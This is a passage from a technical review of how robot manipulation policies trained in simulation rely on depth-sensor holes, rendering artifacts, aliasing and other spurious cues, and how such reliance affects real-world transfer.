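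Blanking a policy's depth input lowers its success rate by much more than training with depth raised it. On picking, the ResNet-18 policy succeeded in 57.8% of episodes with hole-free depth and 17.4% with depth blanked, while the colour-only policy succeeded in 47.9%. The 40.4-point drop therefore erased the policy's 9.9-point advantage and left it 30.5 points below the colour-only policy. Rasool and colleagues suggest that these 30.5 points may reflect unfamiliar input, because no training image showed a flat scene at a single distance. The part of the drop below the colour-only level is 76% of the total for ResNet-18, 71% for DINOv2 and 81% for MoGe-2.

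That estimate assumes that a policy whose depth input is removed can use colour as well as a policy trained on colour alone. This may be false, since the policy trained on exact depth in the two-cue example gave colour no weight. Some of the 30.5 points could therefore come from dependence on depth.

The substitution test gives a partial check, since its depth maps look like those in training. For ResNet-18 on picking, substitution reduced performance by a fifth as much as blanking did, which fits the three-quarters estimate. Substitution's effect was 85% as large as blanking's for DINOv2 and 64% as large for MoGe-2. Either unfamiliarity explains much less of the blanking effect for these two encoders, or the substituted depth itself reduces performance by showing a cube in the wrong place. The results are consistent with both explanations, and in both the policy uses depth.

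Policies trained with holes barely reacted to depth from another scene, so they had learned to do the task almost entirely from colour. The effect of this substitution on picking fell to half of what it was without holes at training hole rates of only 0.9% for ResNet-18, 1.9% for DINOv2 and 6.1% for MoGe-2. The ResNet-18 and MoGe-2 figures are imprecise, with intervals reaching 7.6% and 9.5%, but even those limits are well below the wrist camera's hole rate of 16.4%.

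### How the validity mask leads a policy to ignore depth

With the mask, a policy trained on depth images with holes could in principle switch to colour only where depth is missing, but the trained policies did not. A further experiment separated the effect of the missing values from the effect of the marks.

Rasool and colleagues started with the same noisy depth and the same holes each time. They either left the holes at zero or filled each one with the depth of the nearest valid pixel. Independently, they either marked the holes as missing or marked every pixel as valid. They trained and tested separate policies on each of the four resulting kinds of input. The table shows the picking results for ResNet-18, DINOv2 and MoGe-2 encoders, in that order. The blanking figures in the last row follow from averages in the paper.

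| Value in the hole | Mask | Drop when depth is blanked | Gain over colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Marks the hole | 4.7 / 2.7 / 17.9 | −1.3 / +1.8 / +0.3 |
| Filled | Marks the hole | 5.3 / 4.4 / 23.2 | none measurable |
| Zero | All pixels valid | 16.0 / 22.9 / 56.6 | none significant |
| Filled | All pixels valid | 39.8 / 33.6 / 52.7 | +7.1 / +7.4 / +10.6 |

Filling the holes but still marking them invalid made little difference. The policies still didn't use the depth, though it was now complete and nearly correct. Leaving the zeros in place and marking them valid made the policies use depth again but didn't help, because a sixth of the wrist image now showed a surface touching the lens. For ResNet-18, success was 5.1 points lower than with colour alone, a difference just short of statistical significance. Most of the gain returned only when the holes were both filled and marked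 valid.

Filling the holes from neighbouring pixels adds no new measurements, so the damaged depth maps must already have contained most of what the policy needed. Missing information cannot explain why the gain disappeared when the holes were marked. The policies had learned in training to disregard depth. Rasool and colleagues compare this to other networks with several kinds of input, which often learn to ignore one of them, but they did not look inside their policies to confirm it.

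How well the remedy works also depends on where the holes are. The simulated holes are small and scattered at random, so the nearest valid pixel usually lies on the same surface. When a real robot reaches for a drinking glass, the same method could fill the missing pixels on the glass with the distance to the table behind it and mark them as valid.

### Training on complete depth and deploying with holes

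In the experiments so far, each policy was trained and tested with the same kind of holes. To imitate a policy whose input has holes only once it runs on the robot, the researchers took the policies trained on hole-free depth and tested them in simulation on depth with holes. The table gives success rates on picking, calculated from the differences they report.

| Training input | Input at deployment | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
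|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Colour only | 47.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| Hole-free depth | No holes | 57.8% | 86.1% | 79.0% |
| Hole-free depth | 0.5% holes | 54.2% | 79.7% | 68.9% |
| Hole-free depth | 2.0% holes | 46.9% | 69.0% | 50.6% |
| Hole-free depth | Camera's own hole rate | 43.8% | 62.0% | 41.9% |
| Hole-free depth | 64.3% holes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 40.0% |
| Depth with holes | Camera's own hole rate | 46.6% | 78.0% | 69.3% |

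Holes in 2% of the image, or about five of the 256 blocks, lowered the policies' scores by 10.9 to 28.4 points. At the camera's own rate of holes, the DINOv2 policy scored 14.2 points lower than a policy that had never had depth, and the MoGe-2 policy scored 27.1 points lower. Both differences are significant before correction for multiple comparisons. The ResNet-18 policy scored 4.1 points lower, which could be chance. The substitution test showed that the two pretrained encoders had used the scene's depth more, and they lost more when it became incomplete.

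Missing information explains little of this, because the damage did not grow in proportion to the missing area. A hole rate of 2% did more than 70% of the damage that the camera's full rate did, and raising the rate from there to 64.3% added at most 3 points. The last row of the table is stronger evidence. Policies trained with holes received equally incomplete depth but scored 16 points higher with DINOv2 and 27 points higher with MoGe-2. They did so by relying on colour, which the other policies also had.

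The remaining explanations are artifact reliance and unfamiliar input, which overlap here as they did in the two-cue example. This experiment does not show how much each contributed, but it narrows down which artifact the policies might have relied on. When the researchers trained policies on exact depth and added 20 times the measured noise only at deployment, success changed by about 1 point or less, so the policies had not learned to depend on exact distances even though they were trained on nothing else.

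Rasool and colleagues tested the opposite change by giving hole-free depth at deployment to policies trained on depth images with holes. In 26 such tests, success never changed by more than 4.1 points, and no change was significant after correction. A policy that has learned to ignore depth still ignores it when the depth improves, so a better camera would not help without retraining.

### How closely the simulated defects match a real sensor

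Rasool and colleagues did not run any of these policies on a robot, and their simulated holes are simpler than real ones. The square holes move in every frame, so a part of the cube that disappears in one frame will probably be back in the next. Real holes often form larger connected regions and stay on the same surface. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with holes placed where the real camera tended to have them, and success changed by at most 2.2 points. But they did this at the camera's full hole rate. The policies already made little use of depth at that rate, so moving the holes could hardly have affected success. Placement could matter much more for a policy trained on complete depth, especially if the holes covered the object it had to grasp.

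The simulated wrist camera also works closer to the scene than the real one did, at a median of 14.1 cm against 28.6 cm, although real grasps took place at about 17 cm. At the far end of the real camera's working range, the hole rate was about 6%, still three times the rate at which the clean-trained policies lost 10.9 points or more. The model leaves out the D405's failure to return valid depth below about 7 cm, which matters at close range.

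The study covers one type of policy, one wrist camera and two tasks with cubes. On a third task, pushing an object across a surface, the policies did not use depth or gain from it, so holes could not make them worse. Rasool and colleagues recommend prioritizing coverage at the robot's working distance over precision when choosing a depth camera, and filling holes the same way in training and on the robot. They say this advice still needs testing on hardware.

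### Do other policies react the same way?

A very different policy also tolerated noise well. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PrismWAM*, trained a model that predicts how the depth image will change and derives the robot's actions from that prediction. They trained and tested it at three levels of corruption on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The strongest level had noise of 60 mm at a distance of 1 m, shifted whole depth maps by up to 50 mm, and removed about a quarter of the pixels near edges. Average success fell only from 70.75% to 68.30%. The model still relied on depth, since removing its depth input reduced success in scenes with unfamiliar appearance from 54.1% to 2.4%.

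This agrees with the ACT result on noise but is weak evidence about holes, because apart from the missing edges, the corruption included at most one patch per camera at a time, covering 1.5% of the valid pixels. The model's depth input also has a single channel, with no separate validity mask, so it would lack the cue that led ACT to ignore depth. Nobody has tested whether this is why the model tolerated the corruption.

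An older experiment supports the same conclusion for noise that appears only in testing. *A Long Horizon Planning Framework for Manipulating Rigid Pointcloud Objects* (2020) trained networks on noise-free point clouds to propose motions to a planner. With simulated depth-camera noise, the system still succeeded in 87.9% to 95.9% of trials, depending on the sequence of motions.

Noise did more harm in several policies that turn each depth reading into a point in space. In *EquiForm*, Zhang and She (2026) added only random noise to simulated point clouds. Two existing policies, DP3 (3D Diffusion Policy) and Canonical Policy, quickly got worse as the noise increased. But the noise may have been much larger than in the ACT study. One level was 0.08, which is 80 mm if the unit is metres, more than three times the largest error tested with ACT.

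The form of the input probably matters too. Zhang and She reduced each point cloud to 256 points by repeatedly selecting the point farthest from those already selected. This leaves few neighbours to average over and tends to pick out stray points. They found that this sampling made noisy clouds less consistent from one frame to the next, whereas smoothing made them more consistent.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialActor*, also report that minor depth noise lowered the success of RVT-2, a policy that combines colour and depth from several cameras, by 8.9%. Their own policy adds a rough depth estimate that a pretrained network makes from the colour image, and learns how much to rely on each source. This independent source of geometry helped more as the measured depth got worse. The policy led earlier methods by about 6 points on clean depth, and by 13.9, 16.9 and 19.4 points under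 light, medium and heavy noise.

The largest losses come from an experiment that combines several defects. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* tested 3D Diffuser Actor, which attaches 3D coordinates to image features, on 18 simulated tasks. Trained on clean depth, it succeeded in 81.3% of episodes with clean depth, 55.0% with mild corruption and 15.0% with strong corruption. Strong corruption put random holes at only 0.5% of pixels, but it also removed half the pixels at depth edges, added noise and shifted the point at which each pixel was read. Because the experiment applied these changes together, we cannot attribute the drop in success to any one of them.

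Training on a mixture of clean and corrupted depth raised 3D Diffuser Actor's score under strong corruption to 47.8%, but lowered its score on clean depth to 64.8%. The paper's own policy, which has a different image network and gives uncertain coordinates less influence, scored 84.1% under the same corruption, so missing information doesn't account for the rest of 3D Diffuser Actor's drop in score.

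Cleaner depth does not always help such a policy. In a smaller test on three tasks, the researchers trained 3D Diffuser Actor on strongly corrupted depth alone. It succeeded in 56.7% of episodes with strong corruption and 41.0% with clean depth. RVT-2, trained the same way, succeeded in 24.0% with strong corruption and 52.0% with clean depth. The two policies responded in opposite ways to the same change in input, which is a reason to test other designs before extending the ACT results to them.

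Point clouds can also be artificially clean because they leave out irrelevant surfaces. DP3 normally receives a cloud cropped to the robot and the objects relevant to the task. When *H³DP* (2025) left the desk surface in the cloud on six simulated tasks, as a simple cropping rule might on a real robot, DP3's average success fell from 82.8% to 54.3%. Success fell from 96% to 89% on one task and from 86% to 26% on another.

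## Experiments that change the renderer, textures, lighting and pixel sampling

If only the renderer changes, while the policy, scene, physics, task and camera position stay fixed, any difference in success comes from the images. Students in a Stanford course ran this test in 2026, in an unreviewed project that did not use a real robot. They trained policies in IsaacGym, a simulator with simple graphics, to pick up a tool with a five-fingered hand, carry it across a table and release it. During testing, IsaacGym still computed the physics, but at every step the students copied the positions of the robot and tool into the graphics program Blender, and its ray tracer, Cycles, drew a photorealistic image from the same viewpoint.

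The students compared policies built on a convolutional network with policies built on a transformer, using 32 attempts per object on nine objects from training and three new ones.

| Policy | Objects | IsaacGym images | Cycles images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Training | 64.0% | 6.2% |
| Convolutional | New | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Transformer | Training | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | New | 59.4% | 0.0% |
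| Convolutional, noisy demonstrations | Training | 82.3% | 21.2% |
| Convolutional, noisy demonstrations | New | 59.4% | 34.4% |

The transformer did better with IsaacGym, the training renderer, but failed completely with Cycles, so success in simulation did not predict which policy would cope with new images. Performance generally collapsed in Cycles, but the plain convolutional policy did as well on new objects there as in IsaacGym. Two of the three new objects were spatulas, the easiest tools to grasp in Cycles. This explains why the policy scored higher on new objects than on familiar ones there, but not why its score on new objects didn't drop from IsaacGym to Cycles.

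Missing information is an unlikely cause, because the camera was the same and another policy succeeded in a third of its attempts on new objects with the same Cycles images. The policies may have relied on some feature of how IsaacGym renders images, or the Cycles images may have been too different from anything in training. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

For the policies in the last two rows of the table, the students disturbed the robot's movements while recording demonstrations, except when the hand was closing, and stored the correct action each time. This taught the policies to recover from small errors. Success on training objects in Cycles more than tripled without any change to the renderer. Most failures in Cycles began with the hand arriving slightly too high or to one side, so a policy's score with a new renderer depends on how well it corrects its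 aim as well as on how well it processes the image.

*Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments, from 2015 and 2016, that changed only the image given to a policy trained to reach for a target in a crude simulator. Small shifts of the image, random noise or rescaled colour channels made its performance fall dramatically. It did even worse when its input came from a real camera pointed at the screen showing the simulation. A later policy of this kind worked on real scenes after training on a small number of real images, so a real camera evidently recorded enough for the task.

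### Better rendering during training

Researchers can also train policies with different renderers and test them all on the same robot. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this as part of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, a study with more than 10,000 real trials. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They trained it on five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls, with 100 simulated demonstrations of each.

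The low setting turned ray tracing off. The medium setting turned it on and added other effects, and the high setting also took more samples per pixel and traced light through more bounces. Success on the real robot rose with rendering quality, but the step from medium to high added little. The low setting may have reduced success because the policy learned cues peculiar to that setting or because its images looked less like real ones, and either cause would produce the same ranking.

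*RoboRender* (2026) keeps the simulator's renderer unchanged and uses a video-generating network to repaint the rendered images with realistic materials and light, while preserving the scene's geometry. The paper reports that policies trained on the repainted images work on a real robot without further training. Repainting can remove an unrealistic texture or an overly regular shadow, but the network may add its own regularities.

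Jin and colleagues also achieved a large improvement without changing the rendering. They took a version of the model trained on demonstrations from an unvaried simulator and trained it further by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, which raised average success on the real robot from 5.6% to 33.4%. Varying the scenes during this second stage raised it to 42.8%. As in the student project, the policy performed better after more practice at acting, even though the simulated images were no more realistic. A low score on a real robot is therefore poor evidence about rendering unless the experimenter keeps the training method fixed.

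### Varying one property at a time

*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) tested each kind of randomization on an easier problem before trying it on a robot. A network learned to locate three cubes in rendered images, and the researchers tested it on 250 real photographs. Trained on 20,000 images without randomization, it was off by 7.55 cm on average. Random textures on the table, walls, floor and robot reduced this to 2.52 cm. Adding random lighting did not help (2.66 cm), but small changes to the cubes' colours brought the error down to 1.62 cm, and small camera movements to 1.33 cm.

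The settings had the same order of importance on a real arm. Policies trained only with edits to the finished image, such as changes in brightness and contrast, failed all 20 trials on each of seven tasks. Random textures raised the average to 11.3 successes out of 20, and random lights and object colours raised it to 14.0. The paper reports an average of 18.6 when the camera was also varied, but the seven scores it lists average 17.9.

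Photographic textures of real materials worked much better than computer-generated patterns such as chequers and gradients. If the policies had failed only because they relied on one fixed table texture, any variety of textures should have ended that reliance. The photographs' advantage suggests that unfamiliar input was also part of the problem. However, the photographic set was more varied, which could explain some of its advantage.

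Policies trained on real images can also depend on texture. The researchers trained another stacking policy on 150 demonstrations from the real robot. It succeeded in all 20 trials on the usual table, but in only 1 of 20 with a patterned tablecloth. The policy trained in simulation with randomization succeeded in all 20 trials on each surface. The policy trained on real demonstrations had never seen a rendered image, so its failures came from the fixed background in its training data, not from a rendering artifact.

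Jin and colleagues repeated the one-at-a-time comparison with their much larger model. The table averages results across their five tasks. The middle column gives success in the simulator with textures, lights, objects and viewpoints absent from training.

| Varied during training | Changed scenes in simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 21.8% | 8.4% |
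| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Table height, which the 2017 randomization study kept fixed, mattered most. Better textures and lighting would not prevent a policy from using an object's position in the image to estimate distance.

The policy trained without variation was already failing in the simulator, where only the scene had changed and the renderer was the same as in training, so much of its weakness appeared before a real camera was involved. In every row, the score on the real robot was 12 to 15 points lower than in the simulator. None of the forms of variation narrowed this gap, but it also includes the effects of differences in physics and test scenes, so it does not isolate the effect of rendering.

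Changing the background texture at every time step, instead of once per demonstration, raised the success rate for placing a real cup from 10.2% to 23.1%. Success rates on the other four tasks rose by 1.9 to 5.0 points. A real tablecloth's texture does not change during a task, so this variation did not make the training sequences more realistic. Jin and colleagues conclude that it directs the model's attention to the relevant objects. It also shows the model many more textures, which makes a new one less unfamiliar, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

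### LIBERO-Plus

The largest set of results on single changes comes from simulation alone. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects, and many recent models solve nearly all of them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed these scenes in seven ways and retested ten models. Four of the changes affect the image:

- **Camera:** they moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
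- **Light:** they altered its colour and direction, the strength of highlights, or whether objects cast shadows.
- **Background:** they replaced the textures of the room or the work surface, drawing on a collection of 950 textures.
- **Noise:** they distorted the finished image, for example with blur.

| Model | Original | Camera | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
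| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 29.4% | 14.5% | 12.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% |

None of the tests in this table used a real sensor. When Fei and colleagues changed a light or a texture, the same renderer drew the new scene, so its edges, pixel sampling and other artifacts stayed the same. Losing those artifacts therefore cannot explain a drop in these columns. The policy may have relied on the fixed look of the training scenes, or the new scenes may have been unfamiliar. Blur does soften the rendered edges, but the noise column combines it with other distortions.

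A model may tolerate changes in lighting because it has a second camera, without having learned to ignore lighting. When the lighting changed, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT fell by 11 points in the version with a wrist camera and by 27 in the version without one. Fei and colleagues argue that the wrist camera's close-up view of the object changes little with the lighting. They also replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, but success fell to almost zero when both images were black.

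Fei and colleagues next trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes. In their final benchmark, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes and from 78.6% to 89.3% under noise. The altered images must have contained enough information for the task, so missing information was not the main reason for the earlier failures. Success under light and background changes rose by only 2 to 3 points, from scores already above 90%.

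Switching from a simulated camera to a real one changes light, colour and noise together, so tests that change one thing at a time may give results that are too optimistic. If one change leaves 80% of the original successes and another leaves 70%, both together would leave 56% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT in simulation 2,000 times per condition and found that pairs of changes consistently left fewer successes than this calculation predicts. Jin and colleagues cite earlier tests on real robots in which the effects of most pairs of factors did not compound, so the size of the effect outside this simulator is uncertain.

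Newer models lose less performance, though their overall LIBERO-Plus scores also include changes to instructions, object layout and the robot's starting position. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the original LIBERO tasks and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a policy that also predicts how the scene will change. The policy scored 94.1% with new backgrounds, but according to the paper, the method does not solve changes of viewpoint.

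*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared outcomes task by task, because averages can hide which failures a method repairs. It applied one new training method, JAM, to two pretrained networks, Ovis-U1 and Wan. Under camera changes, JAM with Ovis-U1 solved 71 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With Wan, the counts were 31 and 28, practically no difference. Each policy had one attempt per task, so some of these reversals are chance, but JAM clearly helped more with Ovis-U1 than with Wan.

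Early training on varied images does not guarantee a robust policy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* compares two policies with the same architecture and the same artificially varied data in early training. Both then learned the LIBERO tasks from the original images. The ordinary policy's score fell from 82.0% to an average of 38.2% under the four visual changes, and to 6.3% under noise. DILL, the paper's own policy, had an additional training objective that discouraged it from using viewpoint and appearance. Its score fell from 81.6% to an average of 69.1%, and to 68.7% under noise. The ordinary policy may have lost its earlier robustness while learning the final tasks.

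### How one sample per pixel creates false patterns

Aliasing could give a policy a cue that real images lack. Choosing a ray tracer over a rasterizer does not prevent aliasing, because either can take one sample per pixel or many. *HyperDrone* (2026), a simulator built to produce millions of frames per second, traces rays but casts only one per pixel. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot simulators, lists MuJoCo and PyBullet as rasterizers, Isaac Lab as a ray tracer and SAPIEN as offering both, but readers cannot tell from these categories how smoothly each simulator draws edges.

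In the 80 by 80 image from the Isaac Lab example, neighbouring sample points lie 11 mm apart at a distance of 1 m. As a white box moves sideways in front of a dark wall, its upright edge stays still in the image for up to 11 mm of motion, then jumps by a whole pixel. A real pixel would brighten gradually. If the edge leans by one pixel every ten rows, it appears as a staircase whose steps slide along the edge by one row for each 1.1 mm the box moves. A network could learn to read the box's position from those steps. A real image contains similar information, but in the grey levels of blended pixels.

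Fine patterns can produce a stronger cue. If a panel has a grille with one bar every 10 mm and the simulated camera samples it every 11 mm, each sample falls a tenth of a cycle further along the pattern than the one before, so the image shows broad false bands that repeat every 110 mm. When the grille moves sideways by 1 mm, the bands move by 11 mm. This magnifies small motions, which would help a policy that has to line up a gripper with the panel. A physical sensor would record the bands only faintly. If brightness varies smoothly across the bars and each pixel collects light over the full 11 mm, only about 9% of the contrast remains, and lens blur reduces it further.

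The policy's network can pass these patterns on or create new ones. Many image networks, including ResNet-18, use strided convolutions, which apply a filter only at every second position. If a very narrow filter responds to an edge at a single column and the network keeps only even columns, it detects an edge at column 10 but misses the same edge at column 11. Real filters are wider, so a one-pixel shift usually changes the strength of the response instead of removing it, but this can still alter what later layers receive. A jagged edge that jumps by whole pixels produces such shifts abruptly.

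Engineers can reduce aliasing by averaging several samples per pixel. Faster methods include upscaling, which estimates the missing detail in a low-resolution image, and denoising, which smooths the grain that ray tracing leaves when it follows few light paths. Either may blur a thin object or, when it reuses earlier frames, leave a faint trail behind a moving gripper. In principle, a policy could learn from such a trail.

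A robot policy could plausibly use aliasing as a cue, and the calculation shows that the cue can be precise, but the experiments so far do not show whether trained policies use it. None of these studies isolates aliasing in a robot policy. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) compared eight levels of rendering quality, some with anti-aliasing, by training networks on 30,000 images per object at each level. But the levels also differed in shadows, lights and other features, and the networks estimated an object's pose instead of controlling a robot. Jin and colleagues increased the number of samples per pixel between their medium and high settings and saw little improvement on the real robot. This is weak evidence against a large effect, since they also changed the number of light bounces, and the medium setting may already have had smooth edges.

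### Making the suspected cue point to the wrong action

A drop in success shows that a change mattered, but not why. A cue-conflict test is more informative because the suspected cue indicates one action while the task requires another. A policy that relies on the cue should take the wrong action that the cue indicates, while one that is merely confused by unfamiliar images should fail in other ways.

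In the DILL paper's LIBERO experiment, policies were trained on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right. The views were then swapped, so each view and each task was familiar, but the viewpoint suggested the wrong task. An ordinary policy never completed the instructed task, and it scored 0.73 on a measure of how often a policy carries out the task associated with the viewpoint instead. Unfamiliarity alone would not make a policy competently perform one specific wrong task. DILL completed the right task in 58% of attempts and scored 0.05 on the same measure.

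On a real arm, the researchers paired the target object's colour with the viewpoint during training, then tested the policies with the pairing swapped. The ordinary policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and made the predicted mistake in 47.2%. DILL followed it in 80.2% and never made that mistake. The result agrees with the swapped-camera trial by Xing and colleagues. Both experiments demonstrate shortcuts, but viewpoint is not strictly an artifact of simulation, because real images have one too.

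Maps of a network's attention offer less direct evidence. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of the model π0.5 with regions that a person had marked as relevant. In the scenes it had trained on, the model succeeded in about 83% of attempts, but the overlap was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With irrelevant objects on the table, success fell to about 41%, and training the model to attend to the relevant regions raised it to about 71%. The improvement suggests that the model had been using other parts of the scene, but an attention map does not show which detail in a region changed the action. The test also added objects without altering textures or lights in the rest of the scene.

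Nobody appears to have run a cue-conflict test on a pure rendering artifact, but the grille could be used for one. An experimenter could train a policy to press a button beside the grille, using images rendered at one sample per pixel, and then test it with the bars moved 2 mm to the left inside their frame while the frame and button stay in place. The false bands would move by 22 mm, as they would if the whole panel had shifted 2 mm. A policy that relied on the bands should therefore miss the button by about 2 mm to the left, and should miss to the right if the bars are moved to the right.

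Two controls would help to interpret the result. The first would replace the bands with equally strong stripes that correspond to no position of the panel. If the policy is only sensitive to unfamiliar patterns, these stripes should disturb it just as much, and its errors should not follow the direction of the bars. The second would train and test another policy with many samples per pixel, which almost erases the bands. If that policy presses the button accurately wherever the bars are, the original policy's error comes from how the renderer sampled the grille, not from the bars themselves.

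## Cases in which rendered images reveal hidden simulator state

Developers usually keep privileged state from a policy by leaving it out of the list of inputs. ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, does this in a task where an arm pushes a cube onto a target. The code supplies the exact positions of the cube and target only if the user asks for state, and the tutorial warns against giving such information to policies that work from images. However, the renderer computes those images from the same stored state. The code builds the target as a red and white object in the scene, so an image can show its position even when the input list does not include it.

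In the earlier notation, an image leaks state when O_sim(z | s) depends on some part of s that does not affect O_real(z | s). The red and white target is a leak unless someone paints the same target on the real table.

### The brake light and the printed number

Much of the later work on such cues builds on two papers from 2019. The first, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its input images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and drives worse than one trained on images without the dashboard.

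The brake light is an illustration, not an experiment, but a small calculation shows why a policy might learn to rely on it. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five braking episodes of 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows the driver's previous action. The action changes only ten times, so a policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 990 frames. When the policy drives the car itself, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the policy brakes.

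De Haan and colleagues tested two simple control tasks and three Atari games: Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, they printed a number on each frame to represent the player's previous action. They then trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the number. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. But the policies given the previous actions either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the number improved predictions on the held-back demonstrations but lowered the score in play, so a developer who checked only those predictions would have chosen the worse policy.

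Correlations in the recordings do not show which input is misleading. In one control task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the misleading input was the previous action. It carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs that determined that action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in another team's simulated driving experiment. A policy given the car's past positions predicted recorded actions better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far (144.92 versus 268.95). It also averaged more collisions (6.49 versus 3.38), though the collision counts varied widely.

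To fix this, they trained one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, let it play with different subsets, and kept the subset that scored highest. For the games, another network first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 values. On Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy matched one that used the same compression but had never seen the printed number. The frames with the number therefore contained enough information to play well, and the earlier policies had failed because they relied on the wrong parts of it.

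The brake light is still visible when the policy drives, but it now shows the policy's own last action instead of the expert's. This differs from a rendering artifact, such as a marker that only a simulator draws, which disappears on the real robot.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) deliberately encoded an expert's preferred action as bright pixels at the top of each frame. Control agents saw random pixels there. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, clearly distinguished agents given the cue from the controls in all three games tested.

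Later studies found the problem in other settings and reduced it, but did not always remove it. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) hid whole objects at random during training on Atari frames with an action printed on them. With four frames as input, the method averaged 426.0 on Enduro and 12.2 on Pong, compared with 167.8 and 4.8 for plain imitation. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which networks learned what people wanted from their preferences between pairs of robot motions. The networks picked up misleading cues even with many comparisons.

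Robot policies that imitate demonstrations can also rely on visual shortcuts. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that ACT, the type of policy used in the depth experiments, can exploit irrelevant objects that happen to appear with an action. *When Listening Becomes Easier* found that in vision-language-action models, visual shortcuts consistently enter the representation of the action in early layers. Models differed in how much later layers used the written instruction to correct this.

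### Scoreboards and backgrounds

The second paper from 2019 concerns reinforcement learning, where a policy has no expert to copy. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps highlighted the score and timer in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures. The scenery scrolls backwards as the character advances, so it also indicates progress.

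Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the point at which they had stopped training the normal agent. A level unfolds the same way every time, so an agent can learn which button to press at each reading of the timer without seeing the character. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40, but they are small compared with the remaining gap between training and test levels, so the scoreboard explains only part of that gap.

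To study the effect without the complications of a game, the researchers built observations from a hidden state s in two parts:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f encodes the state in the same way on every level, g_θ encodes it differently on each level θ, and h joins the two. Each part contains enough information to act well on a single level. In a linear control task, a policy can give weight α to f and 1 − α to g_θ. Every α performs equally well on a single level, but only α = 1 works on all levels. Performance on one level therefore doesn't show whether a policy will work on the others, and L_sim has the same weakness. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant values.

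*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict rewards in Atari games and found that in Breakout they responded most to the ball, even though the score was visible. It still recommends removing the score display when testing such methods.

### Markers that robot simulators draw

A marker that shows where an operator has told a robot arm to move closely resembles the brake light. In *Selectively rendering visuals in subsets of camera groups*, a ManiSkill discussion thread, a user wanted to see such a marker while steering the arm by hand but keep it out of the sensor images. A policy trained on images that included the marker could have followed it instead of finding the object. The reply recommends a list of hidden objects, which ManiSkill leaves out of sensor images but shows to human viewers. Its example is the PickCube task, where the policy receives the goal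 as numbers, which a developer can also supply on a real robot.

The documentation for MimicGen, which generates simulated demonstrations from a small number of human ones, describes a marker on the gripper whose appearance depends on the distance to a coffee machine. That distance is privileged state, so any image that includes the marker contains information about it. The documentation also describes settings that switch such markers on and off. Like the ManiSkill thread, it shows that rendered images can expose hidden state to a policy, but not that a published policy has learned from it.

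### Colours, floors and gaps in walls

For these three routes, the sources describe conditions under which a robot policy could learn to use the leak and then fail without it, but there appears to be no documented case of this happening.

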